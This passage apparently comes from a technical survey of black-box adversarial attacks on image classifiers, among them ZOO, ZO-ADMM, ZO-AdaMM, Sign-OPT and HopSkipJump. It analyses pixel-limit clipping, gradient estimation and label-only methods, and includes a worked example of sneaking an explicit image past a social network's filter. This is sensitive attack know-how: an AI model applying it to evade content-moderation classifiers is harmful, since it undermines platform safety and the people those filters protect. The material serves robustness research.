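However, a step that depends on 25 pixels is less reliable. With a budget of 12, about one in twenty such steps would lower f even if f were linear. If the attacker instead spreads the budget over the top 20% of the pixels, as ℓ1-APGD does at first, each of 614 pixels moves by about five grey levels. The average gain falls by 41%, but a step almost never lowers f.

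A gradient concentrated in a few pixels doesn't help much either. A pixel needs a slope of about 0.37‖g‖ to have an even chance of ranking in the top 25 despite the noise. At most seven pixels can be that steep, because the squared slopes of all the pixels add up to ‖g‖².

*Sparse-RS* (2020), which studies attacks that change few input values, reports a similar difficulty outside images. It describes an attack that repeatedly changes the input value with the largest slope as "not particularly effective" with approximate gradients. For its comparison, it instead keeps refining a single gradient estimate at the original input and changes all the top-ranked values together.

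An attacker on images can similarly project only the sum of many planned moves, the remedy already described for clipping. If the gradient stayed constant, 5,000 queries, or 2,500 directions, would raise the cosine between the estimated and true gradients to 0.67, and over 99% of the 25 top-ranked pixels would have the right sign. The projection would also remove noise, because it sets the change to a pixel to zero when the planned moves for that pixel have mostly cancelled. But a sum budget lets single pixels cross their whole range, and the gradient may change a lot as they do.

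Projecting after every step can erase small changes before they add up. This may explain why SLIDE did badly when it changed 10% of the pixels at each step, even with exact gradients. The network trained against Euclidean attacks still classified 65.2% of images correctly, compared with 32.3% when SLIDE changed 1% of the pixels at each step. No published experiment seems to combine the exact ℓ1 projection with an estimated gradient, so the best number of pixels per step for a black-box attacker is still unknown.

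## Can the problem be rewritten so that nothing has to be clipped?

Several methods are meant to keep every image within the pixel limits without clipping. Some replace the pixel values with new variables that can take any value, and others build the limits into the update rule. Most of them keep only the image produced by each step within the limits, so the probe images used to estimate the gradient can still fall outside.

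### A variable without limits

Carlini and Wagner's full-access attack writes each pixel as

x = (1 + tanh w)/2

and searches over w instead of x. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, so every real number w gives a pixel value strictly between 0 and 1. The same trick covers a per-pixel budget if the attacker stretches the curve to run between the two ends of the pixel's own interval. A black-box attacker who both probes and steps in w never sends an invalid image, so here the probes are as safe as the images between steps.

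The drawback is the slope of the curve. The derivative of tanh w is 1 − tanh² w, which factors into (1 + tanh w)(1 − tanh w). The first factor equals 2x and the second equals 2(1 − x), so

dx/dw = ½ · 2x · 2(1 − x) = 2x(1 − x).

This derivative is ½ for a mid-grey pixel and falls to zero at both limits. At x = 0.999 it is 0.002, so ZOO's probe radius of 0.0001, applied to w, moves the pixel by only 0.0000002. Single-precision numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so the probe lands three or four representable values away. Rounding is an even tighter limit on the scores. If f has a slope of 3 along this pixel, the two probes' scores differ by 0.0000012, which is about one rounding step for a score near 10.

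A pixel at exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite w, so the attacker has to start it slightly inside that range. If a black pixel starts at 0.0000005, the two scores used to estimate the slope differ by less than a billionth, and the estimate is usually zero.

In *ZOO*, Chen and colleagues report that the estimated gradients could vanish on MNIST at pixels close to 0 or 1, so they dropped the substitution and clipped the image after each update. On CIFAR-10 they kept the substitution because the attack converged faster with it. They give no figures for either finding. They note that most CIFAR-10 pixels are not close to a limit, which explains why the substitution did no harm there, but not why it helped. Step length may be part of the reason. With their learning rate of 0.01, an update moves a mid-grey pixel by about 0.01 under clipping but by only 0.005 under the substitution. The smaller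 step is closer to the change their successful untargeted attacks made to a typical CIFAR-10 pixel, which was about 0.004.

More precise arithmetic alone might not have made the substitution work on MNIST. Adam moves w by roughly the learning rate at each update, however small the slope. In 3,000 iterations of 128 pixels each, ZOO updates every MNIST pixel about 490 times, so w can change by about 4.9 in total. Even if every estimated sign were right, a pixel that starts at 0.0000005 would reach only 0.009, or about two grey levels, while one that starts at 0.001 could reach 0.95. Starting at 0.001 changes the image imperceptibly, and a probe radius of 0.01 in w would make the score differences a hundred times larger than ZOO's radius does. The failure on MNIST may therefore be due as much to the starting point and the probe radius as to the substitution.

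Even with these choices, image files cause a difficulty because they store pixel values in whole grey levels. Moving a pixel by one level requires changing w by about 0.008 at mid-grey but by about 0.1 at x = 0.98, so no single probe radius in w suits both pixels.

With random directions and short steps, the substitution moves pixels on average as limit-aware RGF does with b_i = 2x_i(1 − x_i). A random change in w moves each pixel in proportion to this factor. The estimated slope along w contains the factor once, and converting the step back to pixel values multiplies by it again. Near a limit, b_i is about twice the smaller room. A pixel there can move very slowly but never gets completely stuck, whereas it can under the smaller-room reading of Yeh and colleagues' formula.

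### Exponentiated gradients

The exponentiated-gradient method was designed for variables that are positive shares of a whole. It multiplies each share by an exponential of its slope and then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. A pixel has two such shares, x and 1 − x, which gives the update

x ← x e^(ηg) / (x e^(ηg) + 1 − x).

The result always lies between 0 and 1. With ηg = 1, a pixel at 0.98 rises to 0.993, and with ηg = −1 it falls to 0.947. The pixel moves further in the direction where it has more room. For a per-pixel budget, the attacker applies the same formula to the pixel's relative position in its allowed interval.

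This update also moves along w. The substitution implies x/(1 − x) = e^(2w), and the update multiplies x/(1 − x) by e^(ηg), so it adds ηg/2 to w. An ordinary gradient step on w would use the slope along w, which is 2x(1 − x)g. Near a limit, the change in x therefore shrinks in proportion to x(1 − x) under exponentiated gradient, and in proportion to its square under a gradient step on w. The table gives the length of a short step as a fraction of its length at mid-grey.

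| Pixel value | Exponentiated gradient | Gradient step on w |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 0.98 | 0.078 | 0.006 |
| 0.999 | 0.004 | 0.000016 |

Adam on w behaves like the middle column, because Adam largely cancels the size of the slope.

The method requires every pixel to start strictly inside its interval. A pixel at exactly 0 stays there because multiplying 0 by an exponential gives 0, so the black background of an unmodified MNIST digit would never change. The update also does not constrain the probes. If the attacker measures the gradient with x ± hu, those probes can cross the limits, as in plain RGF. Probing in w avoids this, but the attacker then has to divide each estimated slope by 2x(1 − x), which magnifies the noise at pixels near a limit.

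### Moving towards the best corner

The Frank–Wolfe method starts from a linear model of f. It asks which feasible image v would be best if the estimated gradient held everywhere, and then moves part of the way there:

x ← x + γ(v − x), with γ between 0 and 1.

With a per-pixel budget, v is a corner of the feasible box. Each pixel of v is at its upper limit if its estimated slope is positive and at its lower limit if negative. The new image lies on the line segment between two feasible images, so it is feasible whenever the feasible set is convex. *ZO-AdaMM* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) cites several versions of the method for estimated gradients or adversarial attacks, including a 2018 attack by J. Chen, Yi and Gu.

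In the earlier four-pixel example, with x = (1, 0.5, 0.98, 0), a budget of 0.1 and g = (2, 1, 2, −1), the best corner is v = (1, 0.6, 1, 0). With γ = 0.3, the image moves by (0, 0.03, 0.006, 0) and f increases by 0.042. The clipped sign step of 0.03 increased f by 0.07 because it moved the third pixel to its limit. Frank–Wolfe moves every pixel by the same fraction of its distance to v, so it approaches the limits gradually.

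Noisy gradient estimates limit the total gain from this method, but not from short sign steps with clipping. After any number of steps, the image is a weighted average of the original and all the corners chosen so far. With 50 directions on Inception-v3, a corner chosen from one estimate achieves on average only about 1.4% of the gain of the best corner, if f is linear and the slopes are roughly normally distributed. Averaging such corners can't improve on that, however many steps the attacker takes. Short sign steps can, because their moves add up, and a slight majority of correct signs can carry a pixel to its limit. A Frank–Wolfe attacker should therefore average the gradient estimates before choosing a corner. Averaging over 5,775 directions would raise the gain from 1.4% to about 15% of the best corner's.

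Frank–Wolfe is traditionally used because finding v can take much less computation than projecting. It has no such advantage for pixel intervals, since clipping takes only one comparison with each limit. The image is also valid after each Frank–Wolfe step, but a probe x + hu around it may still fall outside the pixel limits.

### Splitting the limits from the objective

Operator splitting assigns the two requirements to separate copies of the perturbation. One copy, δ, is fed to the model and updated to raise f. The other, z, is kept within the pixel limits and the budget. The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) then forces the copies to match. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2019) combined ADMM with RGF in *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization* and called the result ZO-ADMM.

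For an attacker who wants to raise f and keep the perturbation small, each iteration has three updates:

z_i ← clip[ρ/(2c + ρ) × (δ_i − μ_i/ρ)]

δ ← (ηδ + ρz + μ + ĝ)/(η + ρ)

μ ← μ + ρ(z − δ)

The constant c sets how heavily the objective penalizes a large perturbation, ρ sets how strongly the copies are pulled together, and a larger η makes δ move more slowly. The multipliers μ, one per pixel, accumulate past disagreement between the copies. Suppose a pixel is at its upper limit and its slope points outward. At first δ crosses the limit but z does not, and each such disagreement lowers μ for that pixel. When μ reaches −g_i, it cancels the slope, and δ is no longer pushed outward.

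The first update is ordinary clipping, which Zhao and colleagues write out explicitly in the published version. The method therefore still clips, but it clips the copy that the model does not score. The printed rules estimate the gradient around δ, which has no limits of its own, so the queried image and its probes can be invalid. On MNIST, the probe radius of 0.5 moves a typical pixel by about 0.018, or between four and five grey levels. Each probe would push half of the black background below zero, so the attacker could not send it to a service that takes image files. The attacker could probe around z instead, but would still have to clip those probes.

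Zhao and colleagues used 20 directions and one-sided differences, or 21 queries per iteration. Their attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were targeted.

| Test | Method | Success | Queries to first success | Euclidean size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ZOO | 98.8% | 12,161 | 1.977 |
| MNIST | ZO-ADMM | 98.3% | 494 | 1.975 |
| CIFAR-10 | ZOO | 97.6% | 9,982 | 0.361 |
| CIFAR-10 | ZO-ADMM | 98.7% | 421 | 0.417 |
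| ImageNet, untargeted | ZOO | 90% | 15,631 | – |
| ImageNet, untargeted | NES | 100% | 4,785 | – |
| ImageNet, untargeted | Bandit | 94% | 1,259 | – |
| ImageNet, untargeted | ZO-ADMM | 98% | 891 | – |
| ImageNet, targeted | ZOO | 78% | 2,110,000 | – |
| ImageNet, targeted | NES | 98% | 34,128 | – |
| ImageNet, targeted | ZO-ADMM | 97% | 16,058 | – |

The query counts and the perturbation sizes were probably measured at different points in the attack. ZO-ADMM first enlarges the perturbation until the attack succeeds and then keeps sending queries to shrink it, so 494 queries may not be enough to reach a perturbation of size 1.975. On CIFAR-10, its perturbations were 16% larger than ZOO's.

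Zhao and colleagues credit the reduction in queries to the second update, which needs one gradient estimate instead of the thousands that an exact solution would take. This explains why their version of ADMM needs fewer queries than the textbook version, but not why it leads ZOO or NES, which also take a step after each estimate. The methods also differ in their directions, step sizes and objectives, so a fair test of splitting would compare ZO-ADMM with clipped RGF under the same settings. ZO-ADMM also requires tuning, with ρ set to 10 on MNIST, 1,000 on ImageNet and 2,000 on CIFAR-10.

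The clearest benefit of splitting is that the attacker can change the measure of size by rewriting only the first update. On MNIST, a version that minimises the sum of absolute changes reduced that sum to 10.5, compared with 22.1 for the Euclidean version. A version that minimises the number of changed pixels altered 18.5 on average. (The Euclidean size printed for this version, 9.72, can't be right, because changing 18.5 pixels by at most 1 each gives at most 4.3. It may be the squared size.) However, ZO-ADMM did poorly in Croce and Hein's tests of success within a fixed budget.

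Zhao and colleagues also tried Bayesian optimisation in place of RGF. This variant chooses the next image using a statistical model fitted to the scores seen so far, then projects that image onto the feasible set before sending it, so every query is valid. It needed only 52 queries on MNIST and 46 on CIFAR-10. However, it succeeded less often, on 87% and 84% of attacks, and its changes to the images were about 4 and 13 times as large as ZO-ADMM's.

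### Projection in a rescaled distance

ZO-AdaMM applies Adam's scaling of each pixel's step to RGF estimates. With all operations taken pixel by pixel, its update is

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)ĝ

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)ĝ²

v̂ ← max(v̂, v)

x ← projection of x + αm/√v̂ onto the feasible set.

In *ZO-AdaMM*, Chen and colleagues (a different Chen from *ZOO*'s) argue that ordinary Euclidean projection is wrong for a step divided by √v̂. The division amounts to measuring distance with a separate scale for each pixel, and the projection has to use the same scales. It should choose the feasible image x′ that minimises the sum of √v̂_i × (x′_i − z_i)², a form of Mahalanobis distance, where z is the planned image.

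In their two-variable example, the attacker wants to raise f = 2x_1 + x_2 subject to |x_1 + x_2| ≤ 1, starting at (0.5, 0.5). In the simplest case, the adaptive step is a sign step, which leads to (0.5 + α, 0.5 + α). Euclidean projection subtracts the same amount from both variables and returns (0.5, 0.5) for any step size α. The attack makes no progress, although (0.6, 0.4) is feasible and raises f by 0.1. The rescaled distance weights the variables by the sizes of their slopes, 2 and 1, so the projection subtracts twice as much from the second variable as from the first. This gives (0.5 + α/3, 0.5 − α/3) and raises f by α/3. With α = 0.3, the attack reaches (0.6, 0.4) in one step.

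The text describes the constraint as a bound on the sum of absolute values, but the printed formula is not such a bound. The starting point is just as stuck under |x_1| + |x_2| ≤ 1, so the argument also holds for the sum constraints that Croce and Hein study.

For pixel intervals, however, the correction changes nothing, because projection in the rescaled distance is the same as ordinary clipping. The weighted distance is a sum with one term per pixel, and a positive weight doesn't change which allowed value makes a pixel's term smallest. This holds for the pixel limits alone and for the pixel limits with a per-pixel budget. The two projections differ only when pixels share a budget, as under a Euclidean or sum limit, because the weights then determine which pixels' planned changes are reduced.

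Euclidean projection can't explain why NES converged poorly in Chen and colleagues' experiments, although they suggest it may. The only hard constraint there was the pixel limits, for which both projections are the same. A likelier cause is that sign steps stay the same length however flat f becomes, so the attack keeps jumping around a good solution. Sign steps also converged poorly in their version without any projection, where the squared size of the perturbation grew from 23.0 at the first success to 28.5 at the end.

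Their convergence proof for non-convex problems with constraints also leaves out the momentum term (β₁ = 0). The error bound includes a term proportional to d/q, the number of pixel values divided by the number of directions sampled per gradient estimate, and more iterations do not reduce it. With 10 directions and Inception-v3's 268,203 pixel values, d/q is about 27,000, so the theorem guarantees little in practice.

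Projection in ZO-AdaMM protects only the images between steps. The probes are x + hu, and they can cross the limits.

### Substitution against clipping, with the same update rule

*ZO-AdaMM* gives more direct evidence about the tanh substitution than ZOO's remarks do. Chen and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 on 100 ImageNet photographs, once with projection onto the pixel limits and once with the substitution. They tested three update rules both ways. Each attack ran for 1,000 iterations, with 10 directions (11 queries) per iteration. The last column gives the average squared Euclidean size of the successful perturbations.

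| Update rule | Pixel limits | Success | Iterations to first success | Final squared size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the estimate | Clipping | 82% | 229 | 84.4 |
| Sign of the estimate | Substitution | 74% | 179 | 28.5 |
| Plain gradient step | Clipping | 78% | 112 | 58.1 |
| Plain gradient step | Substitution | 78% | 159 | 37.9 |
| ZO-AdaMM | Clipping | 78% | 197 | 23.7 |
| ZO-AdaMM | Substitution | 81% | 173 | 28.2 |

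The substitution made the squared size of the perturbations much smaller for the two simple rules and 19% larger for ZO-AdaMM. It also sped up the attack under some rules and slowed it under others. Part of these differences must come from step lengths, since the same learning rate moves pixel values less under the substitution, and the best learning rate for the simple rules came from a separate search. The averages also leave out failed attacks, so they cover somewhat different photographs. The choice of update rule mattered at least as much as the way of enforcing the limits. Among the clipped attacks alone, the final squared size ranged from 23.7 to 84.4.

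The same experiment also tested zeroth-order mirror descent, the family that includes exponentiated gradient. It succeeded on 76% of the photographs after an average of 198 iterations, with a final squared size of 35.1. Mirror descent can use many distances, so this result is only weak evidence about the exponentiated-gradient update.

Pixel limits have a much stronger effect on a universal perturbation, a single change that the attacker adds to many photographs. Chen and colleagues' constraint requires every altered photograph to stay within the limits. If a pixel is white in one photograph and black in another, the shared perturbation cannot change it. If 1% of the pixels in each of 100 photographs were black and another 1% white, independently across photographs, the perturbation could not change about 40% of the pixels. The tanh substitution avoids this by adding the same change to w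 instead of x, but each photograph then receives a different change in pixel values. With the constraint, ZO-AdaMM's universal perturbation fooled the network on 84% of 100 photographs after 40,000 iterations, compared with 74% for NES, and its squared size was 38.4 instead of 67.7.

R-AdaZO, a newer update rule that Qiu and colleagues tested in 2025, keeps most of ZO-AdaMM's structure but computes v from the square of the averaged estimate m instead of the raw estimate ĝ. The raw entries are mostly random error, so their squares are a poor measure of how steep each pixel's slope is. Averaging removes some of that error before the squaring. In the MNIST attack described earlier, R-AdaZO needed little more than a third as many iterations as ZO-AdaMM with the standard estimator. The gain comes from handling noise better, and the method treats the pixel limits as before. In 2026, Sun and colleagues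 still used Adam steps and plain projection in their attack on DeepSeek-OCR. Since their budget applies to each pixel separately, a rescaled projection would have produced the same images.

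## How is the method used when the model returns only a label?

With label-only access, the formulas based on score differences nearly always return zero. The attacker can turn each label into a number, for example −1 for the original class and +1 for any other (in a targeted attack, +1 for the target class only). But this number changes only at the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one label to another, and two probes usually fall on the same side of it.

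Small probes almost never cross the decision boundary. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies 0.15 from a CIFAR-10 photograph in Euclidean distance. A Gaussian probe with σ = 0.001 has a length of about 0.055, but it moves only about 0.001 towards or away from the boundary, because most of its length runs parallel to it. Crossing would take a draw 150 times the typical size. Even with σ = 0.05, only about one probe in 740 crosses. Averaging the labels of many noisy copies produces a smooth score, which Ilyas and colleagues used in their label-only attack, but the attack needed millions of queries. More efficient attacks first find the boundary, then measure there.

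### Measuring the distance to the boundary

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, replaced the score with a distance. Let θ now stand for a direction in which the attacker leaves the original image x, and define

R(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which x + λθ/‖θ‖ gets a different label.

The attacker looks for the direction with the smallest R, the distance at which the label changes. To measure R for the first time, the attacker queries evenly spaced points along the ray until the label changes, then narrows the last interval by binary search. For later measurements, the attacker starts from the previous distance and changes it by 1% at a time until the boundary lies between the last two distances tried, which leaves a much shorter interval to search.

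R usually changes smoothly as the ray turns. If the boundary is flat, at distance c from x, with a unit normal n pointing away from x, then a direction θ of length 1 gives

R(θ) = c / (n·θ).

The distance R shrinks fastest when the ray turns towards the boundary's normal n, so the gradient of R shows the direction of n. R can still jump where a ray grazes a curved part of the boundary.

Cheng and colleagues estimate this gradient by RGF, with a one-sided difference:

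ĝ = [R(θ + βu) − R(θ)] u / β.

The attack averages its gradient estimate over 20 Gaussian directions with β = 0.005, then moves θ against the estimate by a step length found through further queries. Each direction requires its own search for the boundary. Measuring the boundary distance R to one part in 100,000 takes two queries to enclose the boundary within 1% and ten more that each halve the interval, or about 12 queries per direction and 240 per gradient estimate.

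This value of β makes the step βu small only if u has length 1. A Gaussian u for a 224 × 224 × 3 image has a length of about 388, so if θ has length 1, the printed formula would turn the ray by 63 degrees, compared with 0.3 degrees when u is scaled to length 1.

Cheng and colleagues compared their attack with Boundary Attack, an earlier method that walks randomly along the decision boundary and keeps moves that bring the image closer to the original. Each test used 100 images. In untargeted attacks on MNIST, their method reached an average distance of 1.05 with 51,683 queries, while Boundary Attack reached 1.11 with 143,357. On ImageNet, their method reached 3.11 with 237,342 queries, and Boundary Attack reached 3.77 with 260,797. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, their method did slightly worse than Boundary Attack at about 141,000 queries. It also fooled gradient-boosted decision trees in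 about 30,000 queries, although these models have no useful gradient even for an attacker with full access.

### One query per direction

*Sign-OPT* (2019) replaces the search along each new ray with a single query. The attacker moves a distance R(θ) in the new direction θ + βu and checks the label. If the label has changed, the boundary is closer in that direction; otherwise, it is farther away. The gradient estimate is the average of the directions u, each multiplied by the sign of its change in distance.

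Discarding the size of the change loses surprisingly little. For q random directions, with q much smaller than d, the average squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient falls from q/d to

(2/π) × q/d ≈ 0.64 q/d.

The attacker therefore needs 1.57 times as many directions, but each requires one query instead of about 12. This cuts the total number of queries by a factor of roughly 7.6, which fits the 5- to 10-fold reduction reported in the paper.

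Labels are useful at the decision boundary but almost nowhere else. Q labels taken where the boundary is flat give a squared cosine of 0.64Q/d. This is slightly better than two-sided score differences, which give Q/(2d) because they use two queries per direction, but worse than one-sided score differences, which give about Q/d.

### HopSkipJump

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, estimate the normal directly from labels around a boundary image. The attack starts from any image that already has a wrong label, such as the original blended with noise, or a photograph of the target class. Each iteration has three stages:

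1. A binary search on the line between the current image and the original finds a point x′ just beyond the boundary, still with a wrong label.
2. The attacker sends B probes x′ + δu_k in random directions of length 1, and records a_k = +1 for a wrong label and −1 for the original one.
3. The attacker steps from x′ along the estimated normal. The first trial step in iteration t is the distance to the original divided by √t, and the attacker halves it until the new image has a wrong label.

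The estimate is

n̂ = [(a_1 − ā)u_1 + … + (a_B − ā)u_B] / (B − 1),

where ā is the average of the recorded numbers. (For a targeted attack, read "target label" for "wrong label" throughout.) The step moves the image away from the boundary, which lets the next binary search bring it closer to the original.

Subtracting ā matters because the binary search stops slightly short of the boundary. With the recommended settings, the remaining gap can be as large as a probe's typical movement along the normal. About 84% of the probes would then get a wrong label, and the squared cosine would fall from 0.64B/d to 0.44B/d with the subtraction, or to 0.23B/d without it.

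The first iteration uses 100 probes, and the number grows with √t, where t is the iteration number. For an ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 × 3 values, each binary search takes 26 queries. A budget of 1,000 queries therefore allows about five iterations, and 20,000 allows about 40. With 100 probes, the cosine between the estimated and true normals is only 0.02, so label-only attacks also rely on errors cancelling over many steps.

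The table gives the median Euclidean distance from the original after a fixed number of queries. All the networks are ResNets.

| Test | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Cheng and colleagues | 2.07 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
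| ImageNet, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | Cheng and colleagues | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| ImageNet, targeted | Cheng and colleagues | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| ImageNet, targeted | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

HopSkipJump has the smallest distance in every row group, but the two older methods are harder to rank. At 20,000 queries, Boundary Attack beats the distance-based attack in all twelve of the paper's Euclidean tests, although Cheng and colleagues had reported the opposite in most of theirs. The two papers used different images and query limits, and one reports medians while the other reports averages.

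HopSkipJump also greatly narrows the gap in queries between label-only and score-based attacks. In targeted ImageNet attacks that minimise the largest change to any pixel, the median of that change was 0.219 after 5,000 queries and 0.091 after 20,000. The score-based attack by Ilyas and colleagues reached 0.05 with a median of 11,550 queries on a different network. Label-only attacks still need more queries, but the difference now appears smaller than the factor of more than 200 that Ilyas and colleagues found.

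On an MNIST network trained by defensive distillation, which makes gradients hard to use, HopSkipJump succeeded on 86% of images with 1,000 queries and a per-pixel change of at most 0.3. Adversarial training limited the attack to 11% success, even after 50,000 queries. Chen and colleagues suggest that a service could also limit queries near the decision boundary, or return "unknown" when the classifier is unsure.

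### Where the pixel limits enter

The binary search in HopSkipJump needs no clipping to the valid pixel range, because every point on the line between two valid images is valid. The version for per-pixel budgets limits how far each pixel may differ from the original, which keeps each pixel between its current and original values, and so within the valid range.

A ray in an arbitrary direction may leave the valid pixel range [0,1] before it reaches another class. Cheng and colleagues' first ray can point to a valid image of another class, and it then stays in range until it reaches that image. But after a random turn, the ray leaves the range immediately if the new direction pushes any pixel already at 0 or 1 past its limit. For an MNIST digit with 635 black pixels, this happens almost every time. Their paper addresses the problem in one sentence, which adds upper and lower bounds to the definition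 of R. If those bounds ended the ray where the first pixel hits its limit, most turned rays would have zero length.

Clipping every point of the ray is more practical. The ray then bends whenever a pixel reaches its limit, and λ becomes larger than the true distance from the original. The smallest possible R is still the distance to the nearest valid adversarial image. The straight line to that image needs no clipping, so R in that direction equals the line's length. No other direction can give a smaller R, because a clipped image is never farther from the original than λ.

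The same problem affects newer attacks that search along a curve. SurFree and CGBA follow a circular arc from the current image to the original. Both ends are valid images, but the arc also moves perpendicular to the line between them, which can push pixels past their limits, especially near an original with many black or white pixels.

HopSkipJump's steps also need clipping, because the early ones are long. If an ImageNet photograph is 36 away from its original, the first trial step is also 36 long and moves a typical pixel by 0.09. If pixel values are spread evenly over [0,1], that step would push about 7% of them out of range.

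### Which displacement enters the average?

Probes around x′ can also cross the limits. The HopSkipJump paper states that the attack clips at each step when the input is bounded, but its formula averages the directions u_k from before clipping. Huawei's MindSpore implementation (*Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.hop_skip_jump_attack*) clips each probe first, subtracts x′ to get the actual displacement, and averages those displacements instead.

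Using the clipped displacement instead of the planned direction slightly worsens the bias from clipping at a saturated pixel. With Gaussian directions and the average label subtracted, such a pixel gets half the weight of an unrestricted one when the estimate uses the planned direction. The weight falls to about a third (0.34) with the clipped displacement, because clipping also reduces how much the displacement varies.

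Clipping has a more serious effect on the labels themselves. It shifts the probes inward on average, and labels cannot cancel this shift as two-sided score differences do. Suppose an MNIST image has 635 pixels at 0 and the normal to the decision boundary has entries of equal size. If the entries have random signs, the probes shift along the normal by about half their spread, which does little harm. If brightening any of the 635 pixels leads towards a wrong label, the shift is about 13 times the spread. All the probes then get the same label, and subtracting the average label from each one leaves zero.

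When all the labels agree, MindSpore's code uses the plain average of the clipped displacements if every label is wrong, and reverses that average if none is. At saturated pixels, the average points clearly inward. This is the right direction when the inward shift caused the labels to agree. But the labels can also agree because x′ is too far from the boundary, in which case the inward direction comes only from the clipping and gives no information about the classifier.

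How often this matters depends on the starting image. After a binary search between the original and an adversarial image, a pixel is exactly at a limit only if both images have it at that limit. An attack that starts from random noise therefore begins with almost no saturated pixels, though clipped steps can later return pixels that are black in the original to 0. In a targeted attack between two MNIST digits, by contrast, if each image has 81% of its pixels at 0, at least 62% are at 0 in both and therefore in x′.

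Rounding pixel values to save an image file causes a much larger problem than clipping. The recommended probe radius δ is the distance to the original before the binary search, divided by d. For an ImageNet photograph at a distance of 10, each probe changes a typical pixel by 0.00000017, about 23,000 times less than one grey level. Saving the probe as an 8-bit file would erase nearly all of this change. Changing every pixel by one grey level gives a probe of length 1.5, which is longer than the median distance of 0.84 that HopSkipJump reached after 20,000 queries. The smallest distances in the table therefore apply to networks that accept unrounded pixel values, and an attacker who must send ordinary image files should expect worse results.

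### Label-only attacks in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still follows these two approaches. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) contrasts methods that estimate the normal to the decision boundary with those that minimise the distance to the boundary along a ray. It places TtBA, which combines the current direction with the estimated normal, in the first group. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) works on the second approach. It also describes attacks of either type that use gradients from a substitute network as a prior, as in score-based attacks.

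*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still averages labelled random directions but draws them in a latent space, where each point is a shorter list of numbers from which a program reconstructs an image. Like other searches in a smaller space, this helps only if the reconstruction can express enough of the boundary's normal. Whether the probes stay within the pixel limits depends on how the program builds the image. *GuidedRay* (2026), a targeted attack, uses no substitute network and needs only labels and some images of the target class.

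### When some queries cost more than others

The number of queries is a poor measure of how practical an attack is if certain labels lead to penalties for the attacker. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants to get an explicit image past a social network's filter. On X, one account can make 2,400 posts a day but faces suspension after about 5 to 10 violations. Roughly half the queries in an ordinary label-only attack return the original label, here "explicit", so the account would last for about 20 posts.

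Earlier "stealthy" attacks by Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr minimised only these flagged queries. They approached the boundary in small steps from the safe side and replaced HopSkipJump's estimate with distance measurements. According to Salmani and colleagues, the stealthy version of HopSkipJump makes about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. The flagged queries would use up 10 accounts on X, but staying within the daily posting limit would require about 400.

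Salmani and colleagues instead give each query that gets the original label a weight of c* and every other query a weight of 1, and minimise the total weight. They first change the binary search so that each query tests a point 1/(c* + 1) of the way from the wrong-label end of the interval towards the original, instead of the midpoint. If the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, queries that get the original label are c* times rarer than the others, so both kinds contribute equally to the expected total. For c* = 1,000, the total for ordinary binary search is about 2.5 times as large.

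The second change moves the centre of the probes away from the original image, so that fewer of them land on the expensive side, and gives more weight to the expensive answers that remain. HopSkipJump gets the same weights, apart from a constant factor, by subtracting the average label, so only the shift is new. When the previous search followed a straight line, the shifted centre usually needs no clipping because it still lies between two valid images. The probes around it can still cross the pixel-value limits.

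A larger shift lowers the cost of each query but makes the query less informative. The table below gives the shifts that maximise Salmani and colleagues' objective, found numerically for a flat boundary and a large image. The last column compares the squared cosine of the estimate with that from unshifted probes at the same total cost.

| Cost ratio c* | Expensive share of probes | Gain in squared cosine |
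|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35% | 1.05 times |
| 5 | 20% | 1.3 times |
| 100 | 2.4% | 3.2 times |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 5.5 times |

Their experiments on 500 ImageNet photographs show a similar pattern. With c* = 1,000 and a total cost of 250,000, ordinary HopSkipJump can make only about 500 queries. The two changes together reduced its median distance from 23.7 to 12.3 on one network and from 22.5 to 10.7 on another. For CGBA, the distance fell from 10.0 to 6.2 and from 9.7 to 5.6, though the shifted probes alone did slightly better. Across the three attacks that estimate a normal, the shift alone reduced the distance by 27% to 50% at cost ratios of 100 and 1,000.

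At c* = 2 and 5, most improvements were small, as expected from the calculation. But on the second network at c* = 2, shifting the probes reduced HopSkipJump's median distance from 18.3 to 2.7. A 5% gain in accuracy per unit of cost cannot explain that, so another difference between the two runs probably caused the drop.

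## Is a gradient estimate needed if the strongest perturbations lie at the limits?

In the attacks described so far, the attacker measures slopes or distances, uses them to find a direction, and then chooses how far to move. When the model returns scores and the budget applies to each pixel separately, the attacker can skip these steps and search only among images whose pixels are already at their limits.

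### Why the best image is a corner

If f is linear with slopes g_1, …, g_d, moving from x to x′ raises it by

g_1(x′_1 − x_1) + … + g_d(x′_d − x_d).

Each pixel has its own interval, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. The attacker moves a pixel with a positive slope to its upper limit, min(1, x_i + ε), and one with a negative slope to its lower limit, max(0, x_i − ε). Only a pixel with zero slope can take any value in its interval. The best image is therefore a corner of the feasible box, and the signs of the slopes alone determine which corner, so the attacker has no step length to choose.

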